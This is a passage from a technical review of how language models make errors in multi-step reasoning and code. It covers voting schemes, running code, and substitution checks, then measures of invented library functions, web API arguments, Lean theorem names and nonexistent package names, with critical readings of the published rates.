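By the same formula, voting can make a step less accurate. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three gives the right answer only a 23% chance, compared with 40% from asking once. Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Average step accuracy can still be high in such cases, but one such move is enough to ruin the run.

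Their own method, LEAD, lets the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the first votes for a move disagree, then takes a vote among the predictions. Some predictions start one move earlier, so that the difficult move comes second, where the model more often gets it right. The table shows the share of puzzles that o4-mini solved with 11 and 12 pieces of each colour, and the average number of tokens per attempt.

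| Method | 11 pieces (143 moves) | 12 pieces (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14%, 0.3 million tokens | 0%, 0.4 million tokens |
| One call per move, with voting | 76%, 1.0 million tokens | 16%, 1.3 million tokens |
| LEAD | 100%, 3.8 million tokens | 56%, 5.6 million tokens |

GPT-5.2 handled larger puzzles but ran into the same kind of obstacle at 15 pieces. With LEAD, it solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 pieces, using 43.5 million tokens per attempt. That is a lot of computation for a 323-move solution that a short program could produce at once. The models tended to fail on different moves, so a vote among several models might work better, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't try this.

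Voting also helps less when every vote starts from the same long context. On the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B generate parallel answers using as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have taken. The majority answer was only slightly better than a single answer, while reasoning helped far more.

### Running code instead of simulating it

Python always uses the current value of a variable, so if a task can be written as a program, running it removes errors in state tracking as well as arithmetic. Rahmani's tests indicate how much this helps. The right answer in them is whatever Python returns, so an interpreter would have got them all right in a fraction of a second. The model's own simulation was right 85.0% of the time on CruxEval-O, 91.4% on HumanEval, and only 25% on five nested string functions.

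Writing a program is often easier for a model than working through the steps itself. Pushkin and Abbé cite a finding by Opus and Lawsen that models which fail to write out a long puzzle solution can write a Python function that generates it. The small model phi-2 was also no longer at a disadvantage on reworded school problems once Python did the calculations.

The program should cover the whole calculation, though. In the basic MD5 setup, ordinary software computed each step exactly, but the model had to pass the results from one tool to the next. Of the 34 runs that reached an answer, 13 were wrong. If a model writes a loop instead of calling a calculator 196 times, the interpreter keeps track of the state for it.

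The main requirements are a safe place to run the code and the time to set it up. This approach also doesn't suit some tasks because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a tool. For example, a program that can track an invoice total can't easily track what two people in a negotiation have agreed to.

Running code also can't repair a variable that the model bound wrongly when it translated the problem. Suppose eight people pay $71 for cinema tickets, and an adult ticket costs $12 and a child's ticket $7. The right answer is three adults and five children. If the model writes `adult = 7` and `child = 12`, the program finds five adults and three children. Python solves the equations it was given correctly, and no error message appears. Using code has only moved the binding error from the calculation to the first two lines of the program, where a reader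 can find it more easily.

### Substituting the answer back

Putting the answer back into the original problem can reveal a mistake of this kind. Five adults at $12 and three children at $7 would have paid $60 + $21 = $81, but the group paid $71, so something is wrong.

The values for this check have to come from the problem text, so an automatic check should not reuse the program's variables. With the faulty program's prices, five adults at $7 and three children at $12 come to exactly $71, and the wrong answer passes. A fresh call given only the problem and the proposed answer is probably safer than asking the same model to review its work, although it could misread the prices too.

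None of the studies above measured substitution, so it is unclear how many binding errors it would catch. In the closest test, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled the context and the models' accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

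Substitution is usually much shorter than such a recalculation, and a program can do the arithmetic. But substitution needs a condition that the answer must meet, such as the $71 in the cinema problem. A running sum has no such condition, so the only way to check it is to add up all the numbers again, and a program should do that.

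## How to count and catch invented functions in real libraries

Python raises no error when a model swaps the prices of adult and child tickets, but calling a function that doesn't exist stops the program with an error message. Invented functions should therefore be easier to count than binding errors, although the published counts need a lot of interpretation.

### Counting by error message

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran each program and counted an "imaginary feature" if it ended in one of four errors:

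- `ModuleNotFoundError`: Python can't find the module that the code imports.
- `ImportError`: the module exists but doesn't contain the imported name.
- `AttributeError`: a module or object lacks something the code asks it for, such as `np.linear_regression`.
- `TypeError`: the call doesn't fit the function, for example because it uses an option the function doesn't accept.

The rate is the share of all programs with such an error. The test problems came from three benchmarks that require libraries, DS-1000 (7 data science libraries), ODEX (79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (139 libraries). The six models were Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). Even the newest, Qwen3, dates from 2025.

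The paper's abstract reports nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but its tables don't support that wording. The 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's *errors* on DS-1000 that fell into the four types. The tables give shares of all responses only for the three small models, where they range from 5.4% to 22.2%.

The missing BigCodeBench rates for the larger models follow from two other figures. GPT-4's programs failed to run in 20.4% of cases, and 36.6% of those failures were of the four types, which makes about 7.5% of all responses. The same calculation gives 6.3% for Claude 3 and 8.0% for GPT-3.5. (It also reproduces the published rates for Gemma2 and Qwen3, so the method seems sound.)

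Many of these errors aren't invented names. In the samples the researchers examined from each benchmark, the library's definitions alone could explain only 6% to 15% of the cases. In another 34% to 57%, a checker would have had to work out a variable's type. Some of those are invented methods and others are probably cases where the model lost track of a variable's type, as in the earlier `tup.sort()`, but the study doesn't separate the two.

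The measure also misses some invented names. A program stops at its first error, so each run reveals at most one. A line that the tests never reach causes no error. Looking up every name in the library's documentation avoids both problems.

In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to Android, Google's phone operating system. They asked two open models to replace outdated functions in 51 pieces of code and told them which new function to use. Qwen2.5-32B still invented something in 26 cases and Codestral-22B in 21. Usually the new function was right, and the invention was in the code that prepared its inputs. One output used `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which looks like an Android constant but isn't one.

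Scoring code by its similarity to a correct solution, a common shortcut, doesn't reveal invented names, because one wrong name hardly changes the text. In the Android test, Qwen2.5's outputs with invented names had a median similarity of 0.844, compared with 0.827 for those without.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study counts something different. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers and concluded that the field still needs a unified way to measure code hallucinations.

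### Newer models and functions from the wrong version

The error messages also don't distinguish a function that never existed from one that exists in another version. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) built *LibEvoBench*, a benchmark that makes this distinction. They recorded the public functions and parameters in 29 versions of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They counted a function as present in a version only if it appeared in both the documentation and the installed software.

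A program can then look up the function in each answer and classify it as correct, wrong but present in the requested version, present only in another version, or absent from every recorded version.

The benchmark has about 124,000 items in three tasks. In the first, a model fills in a missing call in code from GitHub projects that state which library version they use. In the second, it names a function from a description. In the third, it writes out all the parameters of a named function in a given version. Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models, none of which used thinking or tools.

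The table shows the results of four models from 2026 on the first task. Each cell gives the percentages for PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The prompt included the version and a description of the wanted function with its name removed. All the functions had appeared, disappeared or changed during the period, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary code.

| Model | Right function | From another version | In no recorded version |
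|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 / 84.5 / 89.8 | 0.4 / 1.1 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 1.2 / 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 / 81.5 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 4.8 / 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1 / 78.8 / 79.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 11.8 / 5.1 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.6 / 69.4 / 72.0 | 0.4 / 1.1 / 0.0 | 18.3 / 9.3 / 8.4 |

Models in 2026 still invent functions, though the best rarely do when they have surrounding code to work from. In most of the remaining errors, the model chose a real function other than the one in the original code. Some of those functions may have worked just as well and been marked wrong only because the scoring accepts a single name.

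The models very rarely used functions from another version of a library. Cipollone and colleagues explain that when a model hasn't learned the right function, it tends to fall back on a common one that exists in nearly every version, so the low rate doesn't mean the models have learned the versions well.

When GPT-5.5 had to write out complete parameter lists, 4.0% to 6.3% of its parameters belonged to another version of the library, and 6.1% to 16.2% appeared in no recorded version, depending on the library. Some parameters in the second group may still work, because a Python function can accept options that its parameter list doesn't mention. When the model only had to fill in a call to a named function, about 2% of its parameters belonged to another version and 2% to 5% appeared in no recorded version. Real code uses few of a function's options, so a model can often leave out the ones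 it would get wrong.

Including the version number in the prompt made almost no difference, and the effect was only slightly larger with thinking. In a repeat on PyTorch with three of the models, adding the version raised accuracy on the changed functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points with thinking, while the difference without thinking ranged from −0.1 to 1.6 points.

Thinking generally raised scores, but accuracy on functions that had changed still fell further behind accuracy on stable ones as versions got newer. For GPT-5.1, the gap grew from 5 to 22 points with thinking and from 8 to 25 without. This is roughly what one would expect if invented names come from missing information, because reasoning can't supply facts about PyTorch that the model never learned.

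### Calls to web services

Programs also call functions on other people's servers. For example, to create a calendar through Google's service, a program sends a request to a web address with named arguments, such as `summary` for the title. The address and the type of request together form an *endpoint*, and each endpoint accepts only certain arguments. A model might use a plausible but incorrect argument for the title, such as `name`.

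Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, tested 21 open models on 395 web API requests to Google Calendar, Google Sheets, Slack and Asana. They intercepted each request before it was sent and compared it with the service's official specification. Among requests that ran, 14% to 39% went to an address that didn't exist.

Even when the prompt supplied the correct endpoint, 6% to 31% of the arguments were ones the endpoint doesn't accept. The best open model got the whole request right in 40% of cases. GPT-4o, included as an upper bound, got 77% right, and 5% of its arguments were invalid. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

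The models had to guess the endpoint's arguments, because the prompt contained only its address and the list of arguments was in documentation they didn't have. They were in the same position as a model that knows NumPy exists and has to guess what its functions are called. The result is therefore not a binding error, though it may look like one because the models failed to stay consistent with something in the prompt.

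### Type checkers

The easiest check is to run a type checker, a program that reads code without executing it and looks for calls that can't work. Mypy and Pyright are the usual ones for Python. They read files that list a library's functions and the types of their inputs and outputs, so they can report in a second or two that `np.linear_regression` doesn't exist.

On the three benchmarks above, Pyright flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with imaginary features, depending on the model and benchmark. Mypy flagged 3% to 70%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini caught 2% to 78% when asked whether the code would run, but it took longer than either checker.

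These figures overstate how often the checkers find the fault, because a program counts as detected even if the warning is about something else. Miranda-Pena and colleagues checked a sample by hand to see how often a checker had found the actual fault, and how often a checker could plausibly have found it. The table gives percentages of the sampled cases for the two checkers combined.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could plausibly be caught |
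|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The last column is the paper's estimated upper limit for checks of this kind. The estimate relies on judgement, but current tools are clearly far below it.

Pyright also raises many false alarms. Only 34% of GPT-4's BigCodeBench programs that it flagged contained an error. The paper reports a precision of 1 for imaginary features, meaning no false alarms, but this seems to follow from the calculation, which considers only programs that have an imaginary feature.

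The ceiling exists because in Python an object's type can depend on data that is only available when the program runs. Suppose a program takes some columns from a table with `part = df[cols]` and then calls `part.merge(other)`. In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, `part` is a smaller table if `cols` is a list of names, but a single column, called a Series, if `cols` is one name. Series don't have the `merge` function that tables have, so the call fails if `part` is a Series. If `cols` comes from a file, you can't tell from the code whether the call will work.

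Better library files and better checkers could fix some of the blind spots. Library files often leave out a parameter's type, as with `np.random.choice`, and checkers easily lose type information inside small functions that the program passes to other functions. Unclear requests and faulty tests also lower the ceiling, and better files and checkers wouldn't fix those.

Invented functions are easier to catch in languages where programmers declare types. *Hallucination Inspector* checks Android code against a list of all classes, functions and constants in the official documentation. For a chain of calls such as `f.g().h()`, it looks up the type of `f`, checks that this type has a function `g`, and then checks that the type `g` returns has a function `h`. It found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen2.5's code and 90% in Codestral's, without false alarms. GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, found 67%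 and 56%, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false.

A compiler would also reject such names, but it generally needs the complete project, while the inspector works on a fragment. The evaluation of the inspector was small, and the high detection rate may not carry over to other libraries.

### Grammars and constrained decoding

A grammar is a set of rules that define which texts are allowed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues automatically generated grammars for Python libraries from the descriptions that come with each function. A simplified rule for NumPy would be that only the name of a real NumPy function, module or constant may follow `np.`. Each grammar ignores text that doesn't involve its library.

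When used to check finished code, the grammar found only 6% to 20% of imaginary features. For instance, it missed the nonexistent parameter in `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=...)`. The program had imported `CountVectorizer` by name, so the call didn't start with the library's name and the grammar's rules didn't apply to it. The grammar also rejected some correct code, because the descriptions don't list everything a library contains.

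A grammar is potentially more useful while the model is writing. In *constrained decoding*, software checks each possible next token against the rules and sets the probability of every forbidden one to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

new probability of a token = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose that after `np.linalg.` a model gives `fit` a probability of 0.6, `lstsq` 0.3 and `solve` 0.1. (Real names often consist of several tokens, but the principle is the same.) NumPy has no `np.linalg.fit`, so the software blocks it. Rescaled to sum to 1, the remaining probabilities are 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for `lstsq` and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for `solve`, so the model will probably write `lstsq`, the correct function.

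The method guarantees that the name is real, but not that it is suitable. If the model is trying to write `np.linear_regression` and has reached `np.lin`, it can only continue to `linalg`, which is the right module, or `linspace`, which produces evenly spaced numbers and is unrelated to fitting lines.

The results are rather disappointing. Across nine comparisons, covering three small models on three benchmarks, the share of responses with an imaginary feature fell in six and rose in three. The largest drop was from 22.2% to 18.1%. The share of correct programs also fell in six comparisons, including all three for Qwen3 8B, the best of the models, where it fell by 2 to 5 points. Each answer took about 35 seconds instead of 22.

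In one example, the model was asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that marks each value with a thin line. Without constraints, it used an option called `use_line_collection`. With constraints, it used only valid options but still didn't make the plot horizontal. Miranda-Pena and colleagues call `use_line_collection` imaginary, though older releases of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted it. A grammar generated from the installed version therefore blocks outdated names as well as invented ones, an advantage over just telling the model the version number.

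One problem is that these grammars can't track types. They can specify what may come after `np.`, but not what may come after `result.` when `result` is a variable. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) avoids this with a parser that records the variables defined so far and their types, and updates the rules as the program grows. If the next expression has to be a string, the parser allows only string literals, string variables and functions that lead to a string.

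They use it for small scripts in a video game, where no programmer can correct the code before it runs. The scripts are written in a simplified, strictly typed version of Lua, so the parser can restrict them to any given set of functions. The parser couldn't guarantee this for ordinary Python, because it would face the same problem as the type checkers.

### Supplying the documentation

If a model invents names because it lacks information, the obvious remedy is to put the documentation in its context. But the full documentation is often too long (Slack's specification alone has about 126,000 tokens), so most systems use *retrieval*, in which software searches the documentation and adds only the passages that seem relevant.

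The search can fail because the request and the documentation use different words. Someone who asks for a straight line through data may not get the page for `lstsq`, which describes a "least-squares solution". One solution is to retrieve more than once and use the model's first draft in the next search. An invented name that may appear in the draft, such as `linear_regression`, is a good search term. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eghbali and Pradel in which retrieval reduced hallucinations by 3%, and repeated retrieval improved the match with the correct imports by 15%. That study didn't check whether the code ran.

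Cipollone and colleagues report a larger benefit. Accuracy on missing calls rose by 10 to 20 points for all models when they were given what the paper calls documentation, which was the function's description with its name removed. Without this description, a model had to guess from the surrounding code what the original programmer wanted to do. The gain therefore mainly shows that a clear request helps. It doesn't show how much a model would gain from seeing the function's real name and parameters.

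Even the right name in the prompt isn't always enough. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examined what happens when a prompt documents a recent change to a library. GPT-4o-mini, told about the new function `np.unique_values`, ignored it and used `unique_values` as the name of a variable. Among the cases where models didn't adopt the change at all, 16.4% used the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. Others replaced the unfamiliar name with an invented one. Where models did adopt the new function, the most common fault related to the change was a wrong parameter. (These are shares of failures, so they don't tell us how often documentation fails overall.)

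Such cases resemble binding errors more than missing knowledge, because the correct name was in the text and the model used something else. Adding more documentation is unlikely to help. Repeating the exact call next to the request might help more, much as reminders kept Serval's counts accurate, though none of these studies tested it.

None of them directly measured whether retrieval makes results worse, either. It plausibly can, because a page for the wrong version would lead the model to a call that doesn't work, and long, irrelevant passages would distract it. The safest choice is probably to retrieve a short extract for the installed version.

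If the model decides whether to retrieve documentation, it may also never do so. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and let it think before completing 16,444 PyTorch calls. Every prompt stated the required version, but the model never used the tool. Nothing obvious would prompt a model to look up a plausible name it has written, so software that always retrieves the relevant page seems more reliable.

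### Running the code and returning the error

Running the code settles many of the cases that type checkers can't, because every variable has a definite type at runtime. A model can then use the error message to try to fix the program. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried this with o3-mini, both alone and with a type checker's output.

On DS-1000, the repair raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that gave the right result rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. From an error message that NumPy has no `linear_regression`, a model can learn which call to remove but not what to use instead. It can clear the error with any real function that accepts the same inputs, even one that gives the wrong result.

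The type checkers' output didn't help much, and on DS-1000 and BigCodeBench, o3-mini usually got more programs to run without it. For Gemma2's code on DS-1000, 77.9% ran after o3-mini repaired it alone, but fewer than 60% ran when o3-mini also had either checker's output. The many false alarms in that output may have distracted o3-mini.

Repair reduces imaginary features more than the paper concludes. The paper finds hardly any reduction because it measures them as a share of the errors that remain. On BigCodeBench, that share stayed almost the same for Gemma2 (44.9% before repair, 42.7% after), but the share of programs with any error fell from 49.4% to 22.5%. Programs with imaginary features therefore fell from about 22% of all programs to about 10%. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a much smaller drop, from 7.5% to 6.2%.

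The exception is ODEX, where imaginary features rose from between 24% and 31% of the small models' errors to about 50% of those that remained after repair. Their number therefore increased even though the total number of errors fell. The repairs seem to have replaced other errors in these programs with new imaginary features.

A program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Developers can catch this by testing the program's results and by reading the documentation for any function the repair added.

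### Invented theorems in Lean

Mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Proofs can use theorems from its main library, Mathlib, by name, much as a program calls functions. For example, `Nat.add_comm` states that a + b = b + a for natural numbers. Lean rejects a proof that refers to a theorem it can't find, so it catches invented names even in lines that no test runs.

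Such names account for about half of the errors in two studies. *Construction-Verification* (2026) manually classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1's proofs, and 47.3% came from theorems or definitions that don't exist. A typical invented name is `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which follows Mathlib's naming style. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) looked at the first error in each of Gemini 3 Pro's failed proofs and found that about 49% were unknown names. As with repair, these are shares of failures, so they can't be compared with the rates for Python.

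Some unknown names refer to real theorems. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) distinguishes fabricated names from those where the model forgot to open the namespace, the section of the library that holds the theorem, which is closer to a missing import. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) counts any name that doesn't exist at that point in the proof as a hallucination. This would include lost variables, such as when the model names an intermediate result `h3` but later calls it `h2`. *FATE* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which proofs use a real theorem but get the order of its inputs or the form of its conclusion wrong.

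*VeriSoftBench* is also relevant to documentation, because its proofs depend on definitions from particular software projects. Gemini 3 Pro received either a selection of the project's files or the whole project. The share of unknown names was nearly the same (49.3% and 48.9%), so the extra files didn't help it find the right names. Slightly more proofs failed with the whole project (319 compared with 296), which is weak evidence that irrelevant material does some harm.

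Repeated feedback from the checker seems to work better. *Magenta* (2026) tested two systems on proving 30 problems from a mathematics competition. One of them, Leanstral, can consult Lean any number of times before it submits a proof for the final check. Unknown or misused names caused 15.2% of its errors before submission but none of its failures in the final check, which were mostly unfinished proofs and violations of the checker's rules. Such names still caused 15.3% of the failed final checks for the other system, Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model.

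This method suits Lean unusually well because Lean checks that the replacement theorem proves the statement. A real theorem used in the wrong place therefore produces another error. In Python, a program can still run after a repair replaces an invented function with a real one that does the wrong thing.

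## How to count invented packages

A failed import doesn't prove that a package is invented, and installing the package to find out could bring in malicious code. Researchers therefore look the names up without installing anything:

1. Choose prompts that ask for code.
2. Let the model answer them.
3. Extract the package names from the answers.
4. Check whether the registry holds a package under each name.
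5. Divide the number of invented names, or of answers that contain one, by a total.

Every step involves a choice, and some of these choices move the rate by more than the tested models differ from one another.

### The 2024 baseline

The usual point of comparison is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Half of its prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had a model turn descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into coding tasks. These tasks are rather easy for the models, because a suitable package nearly always exists and some prompts name it, such as one for code that imports the Selenium library to automate a web page.

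The researchers tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript. With 19,200 prompts per test, this produced 576,000 code samples.

Extracting the package names was the hard part, because import lines don't reliably identify packages and only 7% of the output contained an install command. So the researchers also asked the model that had written the code which packages the code needs and, separately, which packages would be useful for the original task. They reasoned that a user whose program fails because a package is missing might ask the same thing. They then compared every name with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

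On average, 5.2% of the names from the three commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.1% and 35.7%. Across all models, the rate was higher in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

### A share of names, not of programs

The models in this study wrote 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were not in the registry. People often misquote this share of names as showing that about 20% of AI-generated code contains invented packages. United Nations University's *The Invisible Threat in Your Code Editor* describes it as 440,445 of 2.23 million code samples, although the study had only 576,000 samples.

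The two kinds of share have different formulas:

mention-level rate = invented package names / all package names the model wrote

generation-level rate = responses with at least one invented name / all responses

Suppose a model gives 100 responses with four package names each, and 80 of the 400 names are invented, so the mention-level rate is 20%. If the invented names are all in 20 responses, the generation-level rate is also 20%, but if they are spread over 80 responses, it is 80%. Spracklen and colleagues don't report a generation-level rate, and their totals aren't enough to calculate one.

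According to the counts in the paper's appendix, only about 3% of the names came from install commands. The rest came from lists that the researchers had asked for, not from programs. A model that has to produce a list may name packages it would never have used in the code.

The wording of the request probably made this worse. When the researchers asked which packages would be useful for a task, they told the model to begin its reply with a package name, but some tasks don't need any packages. For example, one prompt asks for a simple web server built with `http.server`, which is part of Python's *standard library*, the modules that come with Python. The correct answer is an empty list, which the instruction doesn't allow. A model that replied "http.server" would be naming a real module that isn't on PyPI.

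Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the registry lists may already have contained packages that attackers had registered under invented names. That error would lower the measured rate, but standard-library names raise it, so the true rate could be lower than the published one.

### How often the same name comes back

An invented package name that keeps coming back is more dangerous than one that appears only once, because an attacker can find it and register it before the next user asks. To measure how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. They used four models and only Python.

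The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, one to nine times in 18%, and never in 39%.

The first group may be larger in this test than it would be in everyday use. A model's *temperature* controls how much chance affects its choice of the next token. In the main tests, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to chance, whereas they give 0.7 to 1 as the usual default. If the repeat test used the same setting, a model given the same question would nearly always have returned the same list. The test also repeated each prompt word for word, so it doesn't show how often a name recurs when users phrase the same request differently.

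### Five newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses, one per prompt. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces every number in the first three, so their range of 4.62% to 6.10% is out of date.

His extraction method differs from the 2024 one. He took names from install commands and import statements in the responses rather than asking the models for lists. Module names don't always match package names, so he used a published table that matches about 1,157 common import names to packages. If a name appeared only in import statements and the table linked it to an existing package, he counted the line as correct. If the name also appeared in an install command, he kept it on the list of suspected inventions. This is the right distinction, because a name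 can be correct in an import line and wrong in an install command, as with `PIL`, which is imported under that name but installed as Pillow.

He then checked the remaining names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the check the next day. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it both times. A name that did exist counted as real only if the package was older than the model's response. Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 25 were registered after the model had invented them, and a simple lookup in November would have counted them as real.

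The table shows how these checks affect the count for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The first figure is the number of invented names in its responses, counting repeats, according to the earlier versions of the paper.

| Correction | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier count | | 1,394 |
| Correct import names of real packages | 189 | 1,205 |
| Packages that existed before the response | 51 | 1,154 |
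| Names that the registry's rules forbid | 44 | 1,110 |
| Names whose status remained unclear | 11 | 1,099 |
| A variant spelling of a real package | 1 | 1,098 |

Haiku's mention-level rate fell from 4.62% to 3.63%, and the other models' rates also fell by about a fifth. Correct import names were the largest source of error for every model. Only 54 distinct such names accounted for about 900 mentions across both languages and all models, so a tester who checks the most frequent suspect names by hand will quickly remove much of the error.

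The second correction was necessary because the earlier versions had checked responses from 2026 against registry lists from 2025, so every package registered in between looked invented.

Whether to exclude forbidden names depends on the purpose of the count. Nobody can register a name that contains a space, so it poses no danger of this kind. But if the model wrote it as a package name, it is still an invention, and the user's installation will fail. Some of these names may instead be fragments that the extraction software garbled. The choice matters most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate would rise from 4.09% to about 4.6% if its 169 excluded mentions were counted.

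### Two rates, two rankings

The table below gives the results of the November version in percent. The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the share of all responses by the share of prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Of all names | Python names | JavaScript names | Of all responses | Refused prompts | Of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
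| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by names and the lowest by responses, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the rate by names, but it counts as a response without an invented name and so lowers the rate by responses. GPT-5.4-mini answered about 27,400 of the 39,969 prompts, and about 860 of those answers (3.1%) contained an invented name. Measured this way, it ranks in the middle of the five models.

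"Refusals" here include empty responses and the answer "none", which may be correct for a Stack Overflow question that doesn't call for code. The adjusted figure could also be skewed if the prompts that GPT-5.4-mini answered were easier or harder than the ones it refused. Still, a tester who reports only one of the two original rates could make this model look like the best or the worst, depending on which rate they choose.

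Refusals also affect the comparison between the two Claude models. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, did better than Sonnet by both of the paper's measures, and the gap widens from 0.4 to 1.0 points when only answered prompts are counted. Churilov at first attributed Haiku's lead partly to extended thinking, but he withdrew this explanation when he found that his software had never switched thinking on for either model. He now offers no firm explanation.

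The difference in the share of names (3.63% against 4.09%) is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.012 after correction for the ten comparisons between models. But the test treats every mention as independent, and Haiku's 1,098 invented mentions contain only 605 different names, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The three highest rates, from 4.77% to 5.02%, don't differ significantly from one another even on this lenient test.

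### Have models improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the models of 2026 are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, partly because Haiku's 3.63% is close to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But GPT-4 Turbo's figure is for Python alone, while Haiku's covers both Python and JavaScript. Haiku is worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.38% against 3.59%) and better in JavaScript (2.04% against 4.00%).

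Even this comparison mixes two ways of counting. The 2024 study collected almost four package names per code sample, mostly from lists. The 2026 study found about 0.7 per response, because it counted only what the models wrote without being asked for a list. Both studies used the same prompts and report the result as a share of mentions, but they measured different behaviour. The safest reading is that a few percent of package names were invented in both cases, but it is unclear whether the rate went up or down for comparable models.

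The same goes for the apparent closing of the gap between open and commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2's rate is typical of this group, but it is the group's only open model.

### Prompts that lead the model on

Differences between studies can be much larger than this. Spracklen and colleagues found rates of 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4 in Python. An earlier blog post by the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported 24.2% and 22.2% for models of the same names.

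Prompts are one reason. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) distinguish *natural* invention, where the model comes up with a nonexistent package by itself, from *induced* invention, where the user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package and the model writes it. Induced invention was nearly twice as frequent in their tests, although they made far fewer attempts to induce it.

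Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of leading prompts in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They told eight small open models to install and use packages that didn't exist, with 1,000 such prompts per programming language. Gemma 3 4B's hallucination rate in JavaScript rose from 14.6% with ordinary prompts to 88.6% with these. That 74-point rise is larger than both of the maximum rises the paper states (45 points in the abstract and 58.1 in the conclusion).

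A high induced rate shows that a model accepts what the user tells it without checking. This matters because users do arrive with wrong names, for instance from another model's answer. But the model didn't invent those names, so the induced rate is weak evidence of how often it invents names on its own. A study should report the two rates separately.

The distinction between them isn't always clear. The 13 tasks that Krishna and colleagues used include connecting to ArangoDB, a real database, and creating a table in "StrombergDB", which seems to be fictional. The second task doesn't name a package, but no right package exists. One of their prompt templates also asks for five libraries that can do the task, whether or not five exist. A model that always invented a package for the StrombergDB task, and never for any other, would have a rate of 7.7%.

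With 7 templates, 13 tasks and 5 repetitions, each model gave 455 responses per language. The lowest rate in the study, 0.22%, is therefore one response, and the highest is 46.15%. These are generation-level rates, so they can't be compared with the 5.2% and 21.7% from 2024 either.

Researchers can also choose prompts to find as many invented names as possible. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, a tool for *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating many test inputs to provoke failures. HFuzzer found more distinct invented names than an earlier tool. Such a tool is useful for listing dangerous names, but the number it finds depends on how extensively it searches and isn't an estimate of what ordinary users would see.

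### What counts as existing

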